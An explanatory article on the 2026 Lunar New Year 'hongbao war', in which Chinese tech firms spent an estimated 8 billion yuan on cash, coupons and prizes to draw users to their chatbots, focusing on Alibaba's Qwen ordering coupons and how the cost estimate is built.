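# The 2026 Lunar New Year giveaways by Chinese chatbot companies

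## Red envelopes and China's chatbot market before the holiday

In the weeks around the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, the Chinese internet companies Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu paid people to try their AI chatbots. They gave away cash, coupons for tea and coffee, and prizes such as robots, worth an estimated 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in total. The contest became known as the "hongbao war", after the *hongbao*, or red envelope, the gift of money that Chinese families exchange at the holiday.

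The apps gained users. One outside firm estimated that Alibaba's Qwen app had 203 million monthly users in February, up from 31 million in January, though other counts of the app's users differ by tens of millions. Observers also disagree about how many of the new users stayed after the coupons ran out and whether the results justified the companies' spending.

### From paper packets to payment apps

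A red envelope is a packet of cash that people give at weddings and at the New Year. The colour stands for good luck and by tradition keeps evil spirits away, as Global Voices (2014) explained when the custom first moved onto phones. Older people mostly give the envelopes to younger people, especially children and the unmarried. *Online Red Packets* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that money sent through a messaging app followed the same pattern.

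WeChat, the Tencent app that most of China uses for everyday messages, gained a red envelope feature in January 2014. A user could send money to one friend, or put a sum into a group chat and let the members race to claim shares of it. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group version divides the money. The sender chooses a total and a number of shares. The first person to open the packet gets a random amount between zero and twice the average share, the next gets a random amount between zero and twice the average of what remains, and so on until the last person takes the rest. If someone puts in 10 yuan for five people, the first can draw up to 4 yuan. If that person gets 3, the second can draw up to 3.50. On average, each person gets 2 yuan, regardless of the order in which they open the packet.

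Because the amounts were random, the researchers could measure how a gift affected its recipient. Across 36 million packets, each extra yuan received led the recipient to send about 0.18 yuan back to the same group within a day. WeChat also marked whoever drew the largest share, and the researchers found evidence of an unwritten rule that this person should send the next packet.

Tencent seems to have earned nothing from the envelopes themselves. It wanted users to link their bank cards to WeChat Pay, the payment service it had started in August 2013, and they had to link a bank account to send an envelope. Its first holiday campaign, in 2014, ran for seven days. According to Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a card that week, and users claimed roughly 40 million envelopes.

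The second of those figures is more certain than the first. Lu (2015), in *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age*, gives the same two numbers but describes the 8 million only as people who exchanged envelopes. The South China Morning Post put the number who linked cards at 5 million. Xiang (2014) reported that 4.82 million people took part on New Year's Eve and that the average packet held 10.7 yuan. HeTested a rumour of 100 million new payment accounts unlikely to be true. The commonly cited "8 million cards" may therefore be a count of participants. Either way, it was a quick start for a service less than six months old. Alibaba, whose Alipay already dominated mobile payments, said it had handed out 200 million yuan in envelopes over the same holiday.

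A year later Tencent took the idea to television with the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve show and China's largest television event of the year. During the 2015 broadcast, viewers could shake their phones at certain moments for a chance of an envelope from WeChat. According to company figures in *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts* (Shi, 2015), viewers shook their phones 11 billion times, peaking at 810 million in one minute at 10:34 pm, and WeChat sent out 120 million envelopes. Users also sent more than a billion envelopes that night, mostly between friends and relatives.

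TechNode (2015), a site that covers Chinese technology, valued the cash and coupons from the show at 500 million yuan. Sponsors such as the retailer JD.com and the appliance maker Haier supplied them, so the night cost Tencent much less than that. According to TechNode, users had to link a card to withdraw their winnings or to receive an envelope above a certain size. Those who didn't could spend the money only through WeChat. The number of cards linked as a result is again unclear. TechNode reported a rumour of 200 million accounts, which WeChat had not confirmed.

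*The red envelope war in 2018*, from the business school IMD, recounts that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared Tencent's move to the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that his company spent $41 million in 2016 to outbid Tencent for the Gala. WeChat's share of mobile payments rose from about 10 percent at the start of 2015 to roughly 40 percent at the end of 2016, according to figures that Yuan and colleagues cite. Their paper, which a Tencent employee co-wrote, treats the envelopes as an important reason for the rise. It also suggests that their success may have depended on the dense network of friends and family already on WeChat. It is unclear whether a chatbot without such a network could repeat it.

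Baidu sponsored the 2019 Gala, gave away cash through its search app and reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. The culture site RADII noted in *8 Jaw-Dropping Statistics from Spring Festival 2019* (2019) that few people seemed to have used the app before, and that nobody could yet tell how many would keep using it.

### The four companies

Each company entered 2026 with a large business that it could connect to a chatbot, and these differed a great deal.

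Alibaba runs the online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, a food delivery service, the travel site Fliggy, the ticket seller Damai and a grocery chain, and its affiliate Ant Group runs Alipay. Its chatbot, the Qwen app, shares its name with the AI models it runs on. The app opened to the public on 17 November 2025, and Alibaba (2025) announced that it passed 10 million downloads in its first week. Alibaba described the app as an assistant that "not only chats but gets things done" and said it planned to add maps, food delivery, travel booking and shopping. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, that Alibaba wanted Qwen to become the new "everything app", the place where people start whatever they do online.

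Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, had 1.3 billion monthly users, close to the whole population of China. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, was a separate app, but Tencent could place it next to the chats where people already sent one another red envelopes.

ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, so it can reach people who watch short videos. It launched its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023. Links inside Douyin helped make Doubao the most popular chatbot in the country within a year.

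Baidu runs China's leading search engine and says more than 700 million people use its search app each month. In 2023 it became the first big Chinese platform to release a product like ChatGPT, but it then fell behind. Pekingnology repeats an old joke that the company sets off early and arrives late. Users open Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Assistant, with a button in the search app.

### How the industry counts users

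Companies and reporters measure an app's size mainly by its active users. Daily active users are the distinct people or devices that open the app at least once on a given day, and monthly active users are those that open it at least once in a given month. Retention is the share of new users who still use the app after a given period.

These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people open a chatbot every day. On 6 February a free drink attracts 90 more, nine of whom keep using it daily while the other 81 never return. The app has 100 daily users on 6 February and 19 at the end of the month. Its monthly figure for February is still 100, since one visit is enough to count, and it falls to 19 only in March. Retention among the newcomers is 10 percent. A company could truthfully announce 100 monthly users on 1 March, even though 81 of them had already stopped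 using the app.

Companies can choose which of their usage figures to publish and when, so much of what outsiders know comes from trackers such as QuestMobile, AICPB and Xsignal, which estimate app use without the companies' records. When Michigan Public reported on the rush to Qwen, it relied on QuestMobile's estimate that more than 73.5 million people had used the app on 7 February. Alibaba had disclosed no official figure.

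### The market in January 2026

CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the official twice-yearly survey of internet use, reports that 602 million people in China were using chatbots and other generative AI in December 2025. That was 42.8 percent of the population and 353 million more people than a year earlier, but a single use in the past six months was enough to be counted. People who used the AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes a month in them, or less than five minutes a day.

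The survey also shows that chatbot companies had room to grow. More than 500 million internet users had not used generative AI in the previous six months, and fewer than one in five internet users aged 60 and over had ever used AI. But 937 million people already shopped online and 630 million ordered meals, so companies only had to teach them to do these things through a chatbot. Among generative AI users, 76 percent asked it questions and only about 31 percent used it as an assistant in daily life. The companies aimed the giveaways at these gaps. They hoped to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, groups slower to adopt new technology, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

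Doubao had the most users of any Chinese chatbot. The Asia Society, an American institute, put its monthly users at about 163 million just before the holiday. Pekingnology reported 170 million monthly and 155 million weekly users for late 2025, which would mean that about nine in ten monthly users used it in a given week. The share may be that high because users were unusually loyal or because the two figures were counted differently.

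The figures for the other chatbots are even less certain. Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026), published on 26 January, includes a machine-written summary with monthly figures for Yuanbao and Qwen. Its figure for Qwen is less than a third of the Asia Society's.

| Chatbot | Owner | Monthly users before the giveaways | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
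| Doubao | ByteDance | about 163 million | Asia Society, shortly before the holiday |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | above 100 million | Asia Society, shortly before the holiday |
| Qwen app | Alibaba | above 30 million | Caixin, January 2026 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | nearly 33 million | Caixin, for September 2025 |
| Ernie Assistant | Baidu | about 200 million | Pekingnology, before the holiday push |

Ernie comes first in this table, but its users are people who pressed the Ernie button in Baidu's search app, and Pekingnology warns against treating them as the audience of a separate product. Few would have ranked Baidu above ByteDance in January. The two figures for Qwen matter more for what followed, because the app's growth in February looks much larger if it started from 30 million users than if it started from 100 million.

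All four chatbots were already free, so a company that wanted to compete on price had to pay its users. The Asia Society describes a race to become the "default AI entrance", the first AI tool that people open for their daily needs. The companies had reason to think this position was worth the expense, because whoever holds it can steer purchases and collect data on what users do, which helps improve the models. The same analysis warned that if users left once the subsidies ended, the campaigns would be an expensive way to buy traffic.

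### What DeepSeek changed

Chinese technology companies had used the holiday for payments and shopping for a decade. DeepSeek, a much smaller startup, made it a season for AI in January 2025. Just before that year's holiday, it drew worldwide attention with a cheap model that performed about as well as American ones, and it published the model's workings so that others could build on it. Larger rivals hurried to show their own models. On the Monday of the holiday week, Alibaba's Qwen team released one that could operate a phone. Fortune described a video in which it opened a travel app and booked a flight from Chongqing to Beijing.

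Yuanbao's daily users rose tenfold within a week after Tencent built DeepSeek's model into the app, according to Caixin (2026). The jump suggests that people had little attachment to any one chatbot and would readily try another if they had a reason, so a company could lose its lead just as fast.

Chinese chatbot companies wanted to avoid being surprised as they had been a year earlier. Baidu released a new model on 22 January 2026 and Alibaba followed within days. AFP's *Chinese tech giants splash billions on red‑envelope giveaways to boost AI adoption* cited reports that more would arrive during the holiday. The Asia Society expected three from ByteDance and another from DeepSeek at around the same time. The companies also offered money. On 25 January, Tencent promised 1 billion yuan to users of Yuanbao and Baidu promised 500 million to users of Ernie. Alibaba followed on 2 February with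 a promise of 3 billion yuan ($431 million), twice their combined total, as Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) reported. ByteDance had a place on the Spring Festival Gala, where WeChat had become well known for payments eleven years earlier.

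## How the 8 billion yuan estimate is made up

The companies publicly promised 4.5 billion yuan, much less than the estimated 8 billion. Alibaba promised 3 billion, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million. ByteDance did not announce a comparable total. At the start of February it had a contract to supply AI and cloud services to the Spring Festival Gala but no cash plan, according to a machine-written summary in Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026). On 10 February it announced cash and more than 100,000 prizes for Doubao users, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). The nearly 20 billion yuan mentioned in the summary on that page is for AI development and partnerships across 2026, not for the holiday.

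After the holiday, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies had together spent more than 8 billion yuan. *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the bank's reasoning. The site's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) repeats the main sums.

The bank based its estimate for Alibaba on sales rather than the announced budget. Users placed about 200 million orders through the Qwen app between 6 and 23 February, and Alibaba's coupons for ordering through Qwen had a face value of 25 yuan, which gives a total of 5 billion yuan. The bank valued Doubao's prizes at about 1.5 billion. For Tencent and Baidu, it seems to have used the announced budgets. These four amounts add up to exactly 8 billion. "More than" covers costs the bank did not quantify, such as Alibaba's brand advertising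 and the cash that Doubao gave away.

| Company (chatbot) | Form of gift | Dates | Announced budget | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen app) | Coupons for orders, some cash | 6 February to 3 March, after extensions | 3 billion yuan | more than 5 billion yuan |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Cash, robots, drones and other prizes | 13 to 16 February | none | well over 1.5 billion yuan |
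| Tencent (Yuanbao) | Cash | 1 to 17 or 23 February | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Cash | 26 January to 12 March | 500 million yuan | 500 million yuan |
| Total | | | 4.5 billion yuan | more than 8 billion yuan |

The estimate exceeds the announced budgets by 3.5 billion yuan because it includes 2 billion that Alibaba spent beyond what it had promised and 1.5 billion for ByteDance's prizes. Coupons account for 5 billion of the total, a little over 60 percent. The rest is 1.5 billion in cash from Tencent and Baidu and 1.5 billion in goods from ByteDance.

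The total appears in dollars as both $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion because of rounding and slightly different exchange rates. On 2 February, Reuters converted Alibaba's 3 billion yuan to $431 million, a rate of about 6.96 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 8 billion yuan is $1.149 billion, which rounds to $1.1 billion. Two weeks later, The Information, an American technology news site, converted 8,888 yuan to $1,288. That rate, about 6.90, makes the total $1.159 billion, which rounds to $1.2 billion. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) gives "over $1.1 billion", which is correct at either rate. Exchange rates also explain why dollar figures for Alibaba's budget range from $420 million, in TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026), to nearly $434 million.

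### Did Alibaba really spend 5 billion yuan?

Alibaba's coupons are the largest item and the easiest to test, because their total is the product of two numbers. The number of orders looks plausible. Alibaba said that users placed more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February (Lin, 2026, *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*), or about 20 million a day. QuestMobile separately estimated that 19.7 million people took part in the promotion on 7 February. The figures measure different things, since one person could place several orders, but they are close.

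The figure of 25 yuan per order is less certain. It is right only if every order used a coupon and every coupon saved the buyer its full value. The coupon had no minimum purchase, so people could use it on items that cost less than 25 yuan. The Information noted that 25 yuan could buy a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, and Wallstreetcn reports that users ordered about 102 million cups of tea and coffee through Qwen. An order can contain several cups, so at most about half of the 200 million orders included a drink. If 100 million orders were for drinks averaging 18 yuan, Alibaba paid only the price of the drink, and the other 100 million orders used the whole coupon, the coupons would have cost Alibaba 1.8 billion plus 2.5 billion, or 4.3 billion yuan. Orders without a coupon would lower the figure further.

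Alibaba's budget also raises doubts about the 5 billion. At 25 yuan per order, the promised 3 billion yuan would pay for 120 million orders, the number Alibaba reported for the first six days, so the money should have run out by about 11 February. But Alibaba extended the coupons from 23 to 28 February and then to 3 March. It may have decided to overspend, as the bank's estimate implies. It could also have stayed within its budget if the 200 million orders cost it an average of 15 yuan each. Lin describes the budget as "up to" 3 billion yuan, which makes it a limit Alibaba had set for itself.

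Shops and brands may have paid for part of the discount, as sponsors did for WeChat's gifts at the 2015 Gala. Neither of Wallstreetcn's articles mentions such an arrangement for Qwen, and the bank counted the full 25 yuan as Alibaba's cost. Some of the coupons were spent at businesses that Alibaba owns, including its grocery chain and its online supermarket. When a company gives away its own groceries, it pays only for the stock and delivery, which normally cost less than the shelf price.

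Other factors would raise the cost. The count of 200 million orders stops on 23 February, eight days before the last coupons expired. Users had placed about 80 million orders in the previous 12 days. At that pace, they would have placed more than 50 million more in the remaining eight days, adding about 1.3 billion yuan at full coupon value, though demand had probably slowed by then. Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) describes the 25 yuan voucher as only the first phase of Alibaba's plan, and TechNode reported that the company would also hand out large cash envelopes. The bank gave no separate figure for that cash.

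So 5 billion yuan is a reasonable estimate of the coupons' face value, but a less reliable estimate of what Alibaba paid. The orders up to 23 February could have cost the company closer to 3 or 4 billion.

### How much were Doubao's prizes worth?

The estimate for ByteDance is harder to check, and it looks high. If about 100,000 prizes were worth 1.5 billion yuan in total, the average prize was worth 15,000 yuan, or about $2,170. The Information lists humanoid robots, drones, electric cars and 3D printers among the prizes, but a summary in Caixin also mentions smart speakers, which usually cost far less. If 90,000 of the prizes had been worth 1,000 yuan each, the other 10,000 would have needed an average value of 141,000 yuan, which would have required a great many cars and robots.

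Wallstreetcn does not explain how the bank valued the prizes. The bank may have used retail prices, but a buyer of thousands of drones would expect a discount. The makers had reasons to offer one, because the giveaway showed their products to the Gala's audience and some makers were business partners of ByteDance. Caixin reports that Doubao's AI model supplied the voice and language abilities of the robots, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and ran the assistants in an Audi and a Mercedes-Benz on the prize list. The Mercedes prize was the right to use the car, which should cost less than giving the car away, depending on how long the winner could keep it.

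The 1.5 billion yuan does not include Doubao's cash envelopes. The largest was worth 8,888 yuan, but users mostly reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, with 1.66 and 1.88 being common amounts, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. QuestMobile estimated that 144.5 million people opened Doubao on 16 February, its busiest day. If each of them had received 1.88 yuan once, ByteDance would have paid about 270 million yuan. The real amount could be higher, because people could win on more than one day and a few won much more, but it was probably still in the hundreds of millions.

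The value of the prizes matters for the bank's view that ByteDance spent far more than 1.5 billion yuan. If the prizes were worth that much, the cash and the television partnership could easily take the total well beyond it. But if the average prize was worth 5,000 yuan, the prizes come to only 500 million, and ByteDance would have had to spend another billion on everything else to reach even 1.5 billion.

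### The cash from Tencent and Baidu

Cash is easier to value than coupons or robots, since each yuan paid to a user costs the company a yuan. Reuters reported that Yuanbao users could move their winnings to their WeChat wallets. The estimate includes 1 billion yuan in cash from Tencent and 500 million from Baidu, the amounts they announced in January before giving anything away. These are budgets, so it is unclear whether the companies paid out everything they had promised.

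Baidu's campaign was due to run until 12 March, so its payments were not complete when Wallstreetcn described the bank's estimate on 3 March. Baidu offered individual envelopes of up to 10,000 yuan, according to Inside Retail's *Billions in red envelopes*, but the maximum prize is little guide to how much of its budget it used. Any shortfall would hardly change the total. If Baidu paid out only half its budget, the estimate would fall from 8 billion yuan to 7.75 billion.

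The sources give different end dates for Tencent's campaign. Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI war* has it running from 1 to 17 February, and a timeline in Caixin also ends it on the 17th, but both of Wallstreetcn's articles give 23 February. The 17th was New Year's Day and the 23rd was the last day of the public holiday, so one date may refer to the main draws and the other to a later deadline, though none of these sources confirms this. The end date doesn't affect the cost, because the budget was fixed. It matters more for judging whether people kept using Yuanbao without being paid, since users on 20 February may still have had money to collect.

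Caixin is also unclear about when Alibaba's promotions ended. Its timeline lists the Qwen campaign as ending on 17 February, but under the same date it reports that Alibaba would extend its promotions. Wallstreetcn's later end date of 3 March fits the extension and is probably the better one to use for the coupons.

### What the estimate leaves out

According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley's total covers cash, subsidies, media exposure and the traffic that the companies sent to the chatbots from their other apps. But the four amounts that Wallstreetcn reports add up to 8 billion yuan without including media exposure or traffic. If the companies spent a lot on advertising and sponsorship, "more than 8 billion" could considerably understate the total, even if the coupons and prizes cost less than the bank assumed.

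The estimate leaves out the price of two television partnerships, the most obvious missing cost. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was the exclusive AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, and Baidu was the chief AI partner of a separate gala on Beijing's television station. Tencent advertised in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on walls, according to the summary in Caixin. Alibaba paid no outside company to promote Qwen inside Taobao, but it gave up whatever another advertiser would have paid for the space.

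Running the chatbots also cost money. Doubao handled more than 1.9 billion AI queries on the night of the Gala. If each had cost ByteDance 0.1 yuan in computing, a figure assumed only to show the scale, the night would have added about 190 million yuan, much less than the 5 billion attributed to Alibaba's coupons. This cost would also be hard to separate from ByteDance's ordinary costs, because many people would have used Doubao that night anyway.

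The 8 billion yuan total also excludes spending by smaller participants, such as Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Li (2026), in *30亿请客 vs 社交派对*, counted Ant among the companies competing for users over the holiday. Ant promoted Afu, an AI app that answers medical questions, with health-themed versions of the "fortune cards" that people collect at the New Year. It also offered cash to new users, as Caixin reported. On 17 February, Afu was first on Apple's chart of free apps in China, ahead of Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen.

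## Alibaba's coupons for ordering through Qwen

From 6 February, people who updated the Qwen app received a coupon for 25 yuan ($3.60), enough for a milk tea. According to Pekingnology, they had to place the order inside Qwen's chat box. They could not use the coupon at a shop counter or in an ordinary delivery app.

Alibaba wanted people to get used to ordering through a chatbot, which the industry calls agentic commerce. The chatbot finds a shop that sells what the customer asks for, places the order and starts the payment. Qwen had offered this for only three weeks. At the launch on 15 January, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia asked the app for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. The app placed the order, applied discounts and completed the payment within the chat, and the tea arrived shortly afterwards, according to Alibaba (2026).

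### From the coupon to the cup

More than 300,000 tea and coffee shops accepted the coupon. They included the chains Heytea, Nayuki, Luckin Coffee and Mixue, according to RealTime Mandarin's *AI agents compete in Spring Festival marketing push*. Placing a first order took six steps.

| Step | What the user does | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Updates the app | Qwen app |
| Request | Types or says that they want a milk tea | Qwen's language model |
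| Choice | Picks a drink from a nearby shop and says how they like it | The language model, with shops and prices from Taobao's delivery service |
| Order | Confirms the drink and the address | Taobao's delivery service |
| Payment | Approves the amount left after the coupon | Alipay |
| Delivery | Waits | A courier |

English-language reports call the delivery service Taobao Instant Commerce or Taobao Flash Sales. New users had to connect it to Qwen before they could order. *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a trial by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The tester linked a Taobao account, then asked for coffee. Qwen suggested an Americano from Luckin and a delivery address based on the phone's location. The tester could then tap "Choose it" and pay with Alipay. Michigan Public reported that Qwen had existing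 Alipay users' locations and delivery addresses, and that these users could pay with one tap.

The language model mainly turns an ordinary sentence into details that a delivery system can use. If someone writes "something warm and not too sweet, under 15 yuan, to my office", the model has to identify a type of drink, a sugar level, a price limit and an address. Its training data doesn't show which shops are open or what they charge today, so those details have to come from Taobao. The model then presents the matching drinks and handles any changes the customer wants.

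A request for "a milk tea" hardly tests the model, since a search box could handle it almost as well. The harder part was probably connecting the model to shops, accounts and payments. EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) reports that a purchase took two or three turns of conversation, less than half the usual number in app-based ordering. Ordinary delivery apps don't involve a conversation, so the article may be comparing turns with taps or screens.

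Customers still made the main decisions. In Michigan Public's account, they picked the drink themselves, and Alibaba said that no payment went through without their explicit confirmation. The chatbot did the searching and form-filling, although Long Văn (2026) writes in *Cuộc chiến lì xì AI ở Trung Quốc* that users had to hand the whole ordering process to the AI. Qwen did less for general shopping in January, when users could get recommendations there but had to go to Taobao to buy.

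The coupon could have made cheaper drinks free, but customers paid 0.01 yuan a cup, Inside Retail reported. Long Văn explains that Alibaba charged this amount deliberately, so that Alipay would record a real transaction and customers would activate the account authorisation. If all of the roughly 200 million orders had brought in 0.01 yuan, the total would have been only 2 million yuan. The authorisation was worth much more because it made the next order easier, much as linked bank accounts had done for Tencent in 2014.

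Linking accounts also gave one app access to a person's location, address, purchases and payment methods. According to Chen and Zhang, analysts warned in January that Qwen would face privacy and data security problems in handling payments.

### Coupons for bringing in friends

Users could earn more coupons by inviting others to install the app. The inviter and each newcomer both received a 25 yuan coupon, and each person could collect up to 21 coupons, worth 525 yuan, as GMT8 Press (2026) reported. If the limit included the coupon for updating the app, a user reached it after bringing in 20 people. With one coupon for each newcomer, the group would have held 41 coupons worth 1,025 yuan, and Alibaba would have paid up to about 51 yuan per new user.

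The newcomers could send invitations too, so the app could spread quickly even if nobody came near the limit. If one person brings in two friends, each of them brings in two more, and this continues for five rounds, the group grows to 63 people. They hold 125 coupons, with one for the first person and two for each of the 62 newcomers. These cost Alibaba at most 3,125 yuan, or about 50 yuan per newcomer, almost regardless of who sends the invitations.

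Alibaba also gave coupons to people who already had the app. If it had 30 million monthly users in January and each spent one coupon, those coupons would have cost up to 750 million yuan. With 100 million users, the higher of the two January figures, they would have cost up to 2.5 billion yuan. Alibaba may still have thought this worthwhile, since many of these people had presumably never bought anything through a chatbot.

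Anyone who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for a larger prize of up to 10,000 yuan, according to *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026). But WeChat blocked Qwen's sharing codes on the first day, so users had to find other ways to send invitations.

### The outage and the pause in coupons

Jack Ma, who stepped down as Alibaba's chairman in 2019, met the Qwen team on 4 February, two days before the coupons started. By Alibaba's count, users placed 1 million orders in the first three hours, 5 million in the first five and 10 million in the first nine. The average rate rose from about 330,000 orders an hour in the first three hours to 2 million an hour in the next two, then fell to 1.25 million an hour in the last four. Orders may have slowed after the fifth hour because the app was failing, or because fewer people wanted tea at that time of day.

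On the first day of the campaign, users in several parts of China could not open its page, and Alibaba told Yicai that it was "urgently adding resources". Caixin reported that the rush of downloads overwhelmed Qwen's systems and frustrated many new users. The downloads also pushed the app to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in China.

The problems continued on Sunday, 8 February, when Qwen's official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, posted that the chatbot was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. Baptista (2026) reported in *Alibaba's overloaded AI chatbot stops issuing coupons, asks shoppers for patience* that Alibaba had temporarily stopped issuing coupons by Monday. When Reuters tried to buy something that day, the chatbot refused in several wordings, each time citing the number of people taking part. It also said that coupons would remain valid until 28 February.

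Alibaba declined to comment on the technical difficulties, so it is unclear which part of the system was short of capacity. It could have been the computers running the language model, the system that issued coupons or the delivery service. Alibaba may also have slowed the orders to give the shops time to catch up.

The refusals probably did not affect everyone for long. If Alibaba's count of 120 million orders by 11 February is right, many people must have been able to order for much of that time.

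Alibaba then extended the campaign in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Coupons begin, with the first phase due to end on 12 February |
| By 9 February | Alibaba pauses new coupons; existing ones remain valid until 28 February |
| 13 February | Planned start of a second phase, with cash envelopes of up to 2,888 yuan |
| 14 February | Alibaba offers ten more coupons per user, which people can claim until 17 February |
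| 3 March | Last coupons expire after a further extension |

Some of the confusion about when the campaign ended probably comes from mixing up the last day to claim a coupon with the last day to spend one. The ten extra coupons were also worth 25 yuan each, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days*. Someone who had already collected the maximum of 21 could therefore have had 31 coupons, worth a total of 775 yuan. The new coupons covered more kinds of purchase than the first ones, and Alibaba used them to promote Qwen's newer functions, such as buying cinema tickets and passes to tourist attractions.

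### Tea shops and couriers

Orders came in faster than many shops could fill them. Dzwww, a Chinese news site, described photos and videos of tea shops overwhelmed by delivery workers that spread online over the first weekend. Caixin published a photograph of couriers lined up outside a milk tea shop in Zhengzhou, in central China, on 6 February.

RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter for people learning Chinese, translated several comments from the Chinese press. One shop owner was too busy to check the numbers but thought orders were several times higher than usual. A courier reported that all the nearby tea shops were swamped and all the courier's orders were late. The courier was disputing the penalties with the delivery platform. The newsletter reports that many outlets closed because they did not have enough staff to fill the orders.

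Given these accounts, the orders must have been spread very unevenly. Ten million orders divided equally among 300,000 shops would be about 33 per shop in nine hours, or fewer than four an hour, which most shops could manage. If half of the orders went to a tenth of the shops, each of those shops would have received about 167, or 19 an hour, on top of its normal trade. Well-known chains in city centres probably got the most. The chatbot may have made the imbalance worse if it suggested the same few nearby shops to everyone, since delivery apps show customers a longer list.

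The comments come from a few people on the busiest days, so they are better evidence of how bad the rush could get than of how long it lasted. It is also unclear whether couriers gained or lost money. Those paid by the delivery could earn more when orders rose, but long queues limited how many trips they could make, and penalties for lateness could offset some of the extra income. Some couriers were penalized for delays at shops that Alibaba's promotion had caused and that they could not prevent.

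Shop owners had a stronger reason to welcome the promotion. GMT8 Press expected delivery subsidies to help keep drink sales high in the first quarter, and reported that price competition between the chains was easing. Kudi Coffee, for example, had cut its list of low-priced drinks to between three and seven from 1 February. But the trade had already been through nearly half a year of heavy discounting by delivery companies, according to a Chinese article quoted by RealTime Mandarin. Staff in many shops had probably dealt with subsidised rushes before.

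Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told Michigan Public that he tried Qwen to get a free milk tea, got one and did not use the app again.

### What people ordered

Nearly all the figures on orders, including the total of nearly 200 million, come from Alibaba, its affiliates or reports that repeat their numbers. EHangzhou, the English-language site of the city where Alibaba has its headquarters, breaks down the drinks as follows:

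| Drink | Cups ordered through Qwen | Share of cups |
|---|---|---|
| Milk tea | 55 million | 54 percent |
| Fruit tea | 35.16 million | 35 percent |
| Coffee | 11.38 million | 11 percent |

It is less clear what the other orders were for. Alibaba had added its grocery chain Freshippo, its online supermarket and the ticket seller Damai to Qwen on 6 February. EHangzhou reports that people bought more than 3,000 metric tons of eggs, as much as a medium-sized county eats in a year. At 60 grams an egg, that is about 50 million eggs. If people bought them in boxes of 30, that would be around 1.7 million orders, less than 1 percent of the total. Most of the orders without a drink must have been for other groceries, meals, holiday goods and tickets.

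According to EHangzhou, the number of orders means that roughly one in ten people in China tried the service. That does not follow from the number of orders alone, because one person could use many coupons. One in ten would be about 140 million people, averaging 1.4 orders each. If customers averaged four orders each, there were only 50 million of them, or about one person in 28.

The coupons explain the surge much better than Qwen3.5-Plus, the language model to which the same article attributes it. Alibaba released that model on 16 February, but about 60 percent of the orders had come in by 11 February, when the app ran on the older Qwen3.

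Payment figures from Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, offer a partial but not independent check on the total, and they do not match it. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) reported that AI Pay, the Alipay service for paying through AI, passed 100 million users during the holiday and handled more than 120 million transactions in February. If customers had paid for every Qwen order with AI Pay, it would have handled nearly 200 million transactions by 23 February. Some customers may have paid another way, especially for tickets and travel, because AI Pay at first worked only with Taobao's delivery service. The order count could also include purchases that customers later cancelled. Or Ant's figure may cover only part of the month, since Alibaba also reported 120 million orders for the first six days.

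Travel bookings may be better evidence than tea orders of whether people trusted a chatbot with their own money. Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, said that orders generated by AI rose more than eightfold from before the holiday and ticket bookings through AI rose more than 24 times. The average air ticket cost over 700 yuan and the average hotel room nearly 300 yuan a night. A 25 yuan coupon would cover less than 4 percent of that air fare, so these customers paid most of the price themselves, even if they received one of Alibaba's extra discounts on Fliggy bookings.

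But the growth rates are hard to interpret without the number of bookings. Qwen had been able to book travel for only a few weeks, and if it had handled 1,000 ticket orders before the holiday, a 24-fold rise would bring the total to 24,000. Travel also increases at the New Year whether or not people use AI. Fliggy's total ticket bookings rose more than 80 percent from the previous year's holiday.

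### Who the buyers were

Nearly half of the 120 million orders in the first six days came from counties and rural areas, Wang (2026) reported on Alibaba's own news site. About 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through Qwen. The chatbot companies had hoped to reach both older people and people outside the big cities. Ordering by voice could help people who find typing or small menus difficult.

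The share from counties is hard to judge without knowing what is normal for Taobao's delivery service. If nearly half of its usual orders also come from counties, ordering through the chatbot was no more common there than ordering through the service in general. Chinese counties include large towns as well as villages, and some customers may have been city workers who had already gone home for the New Year.

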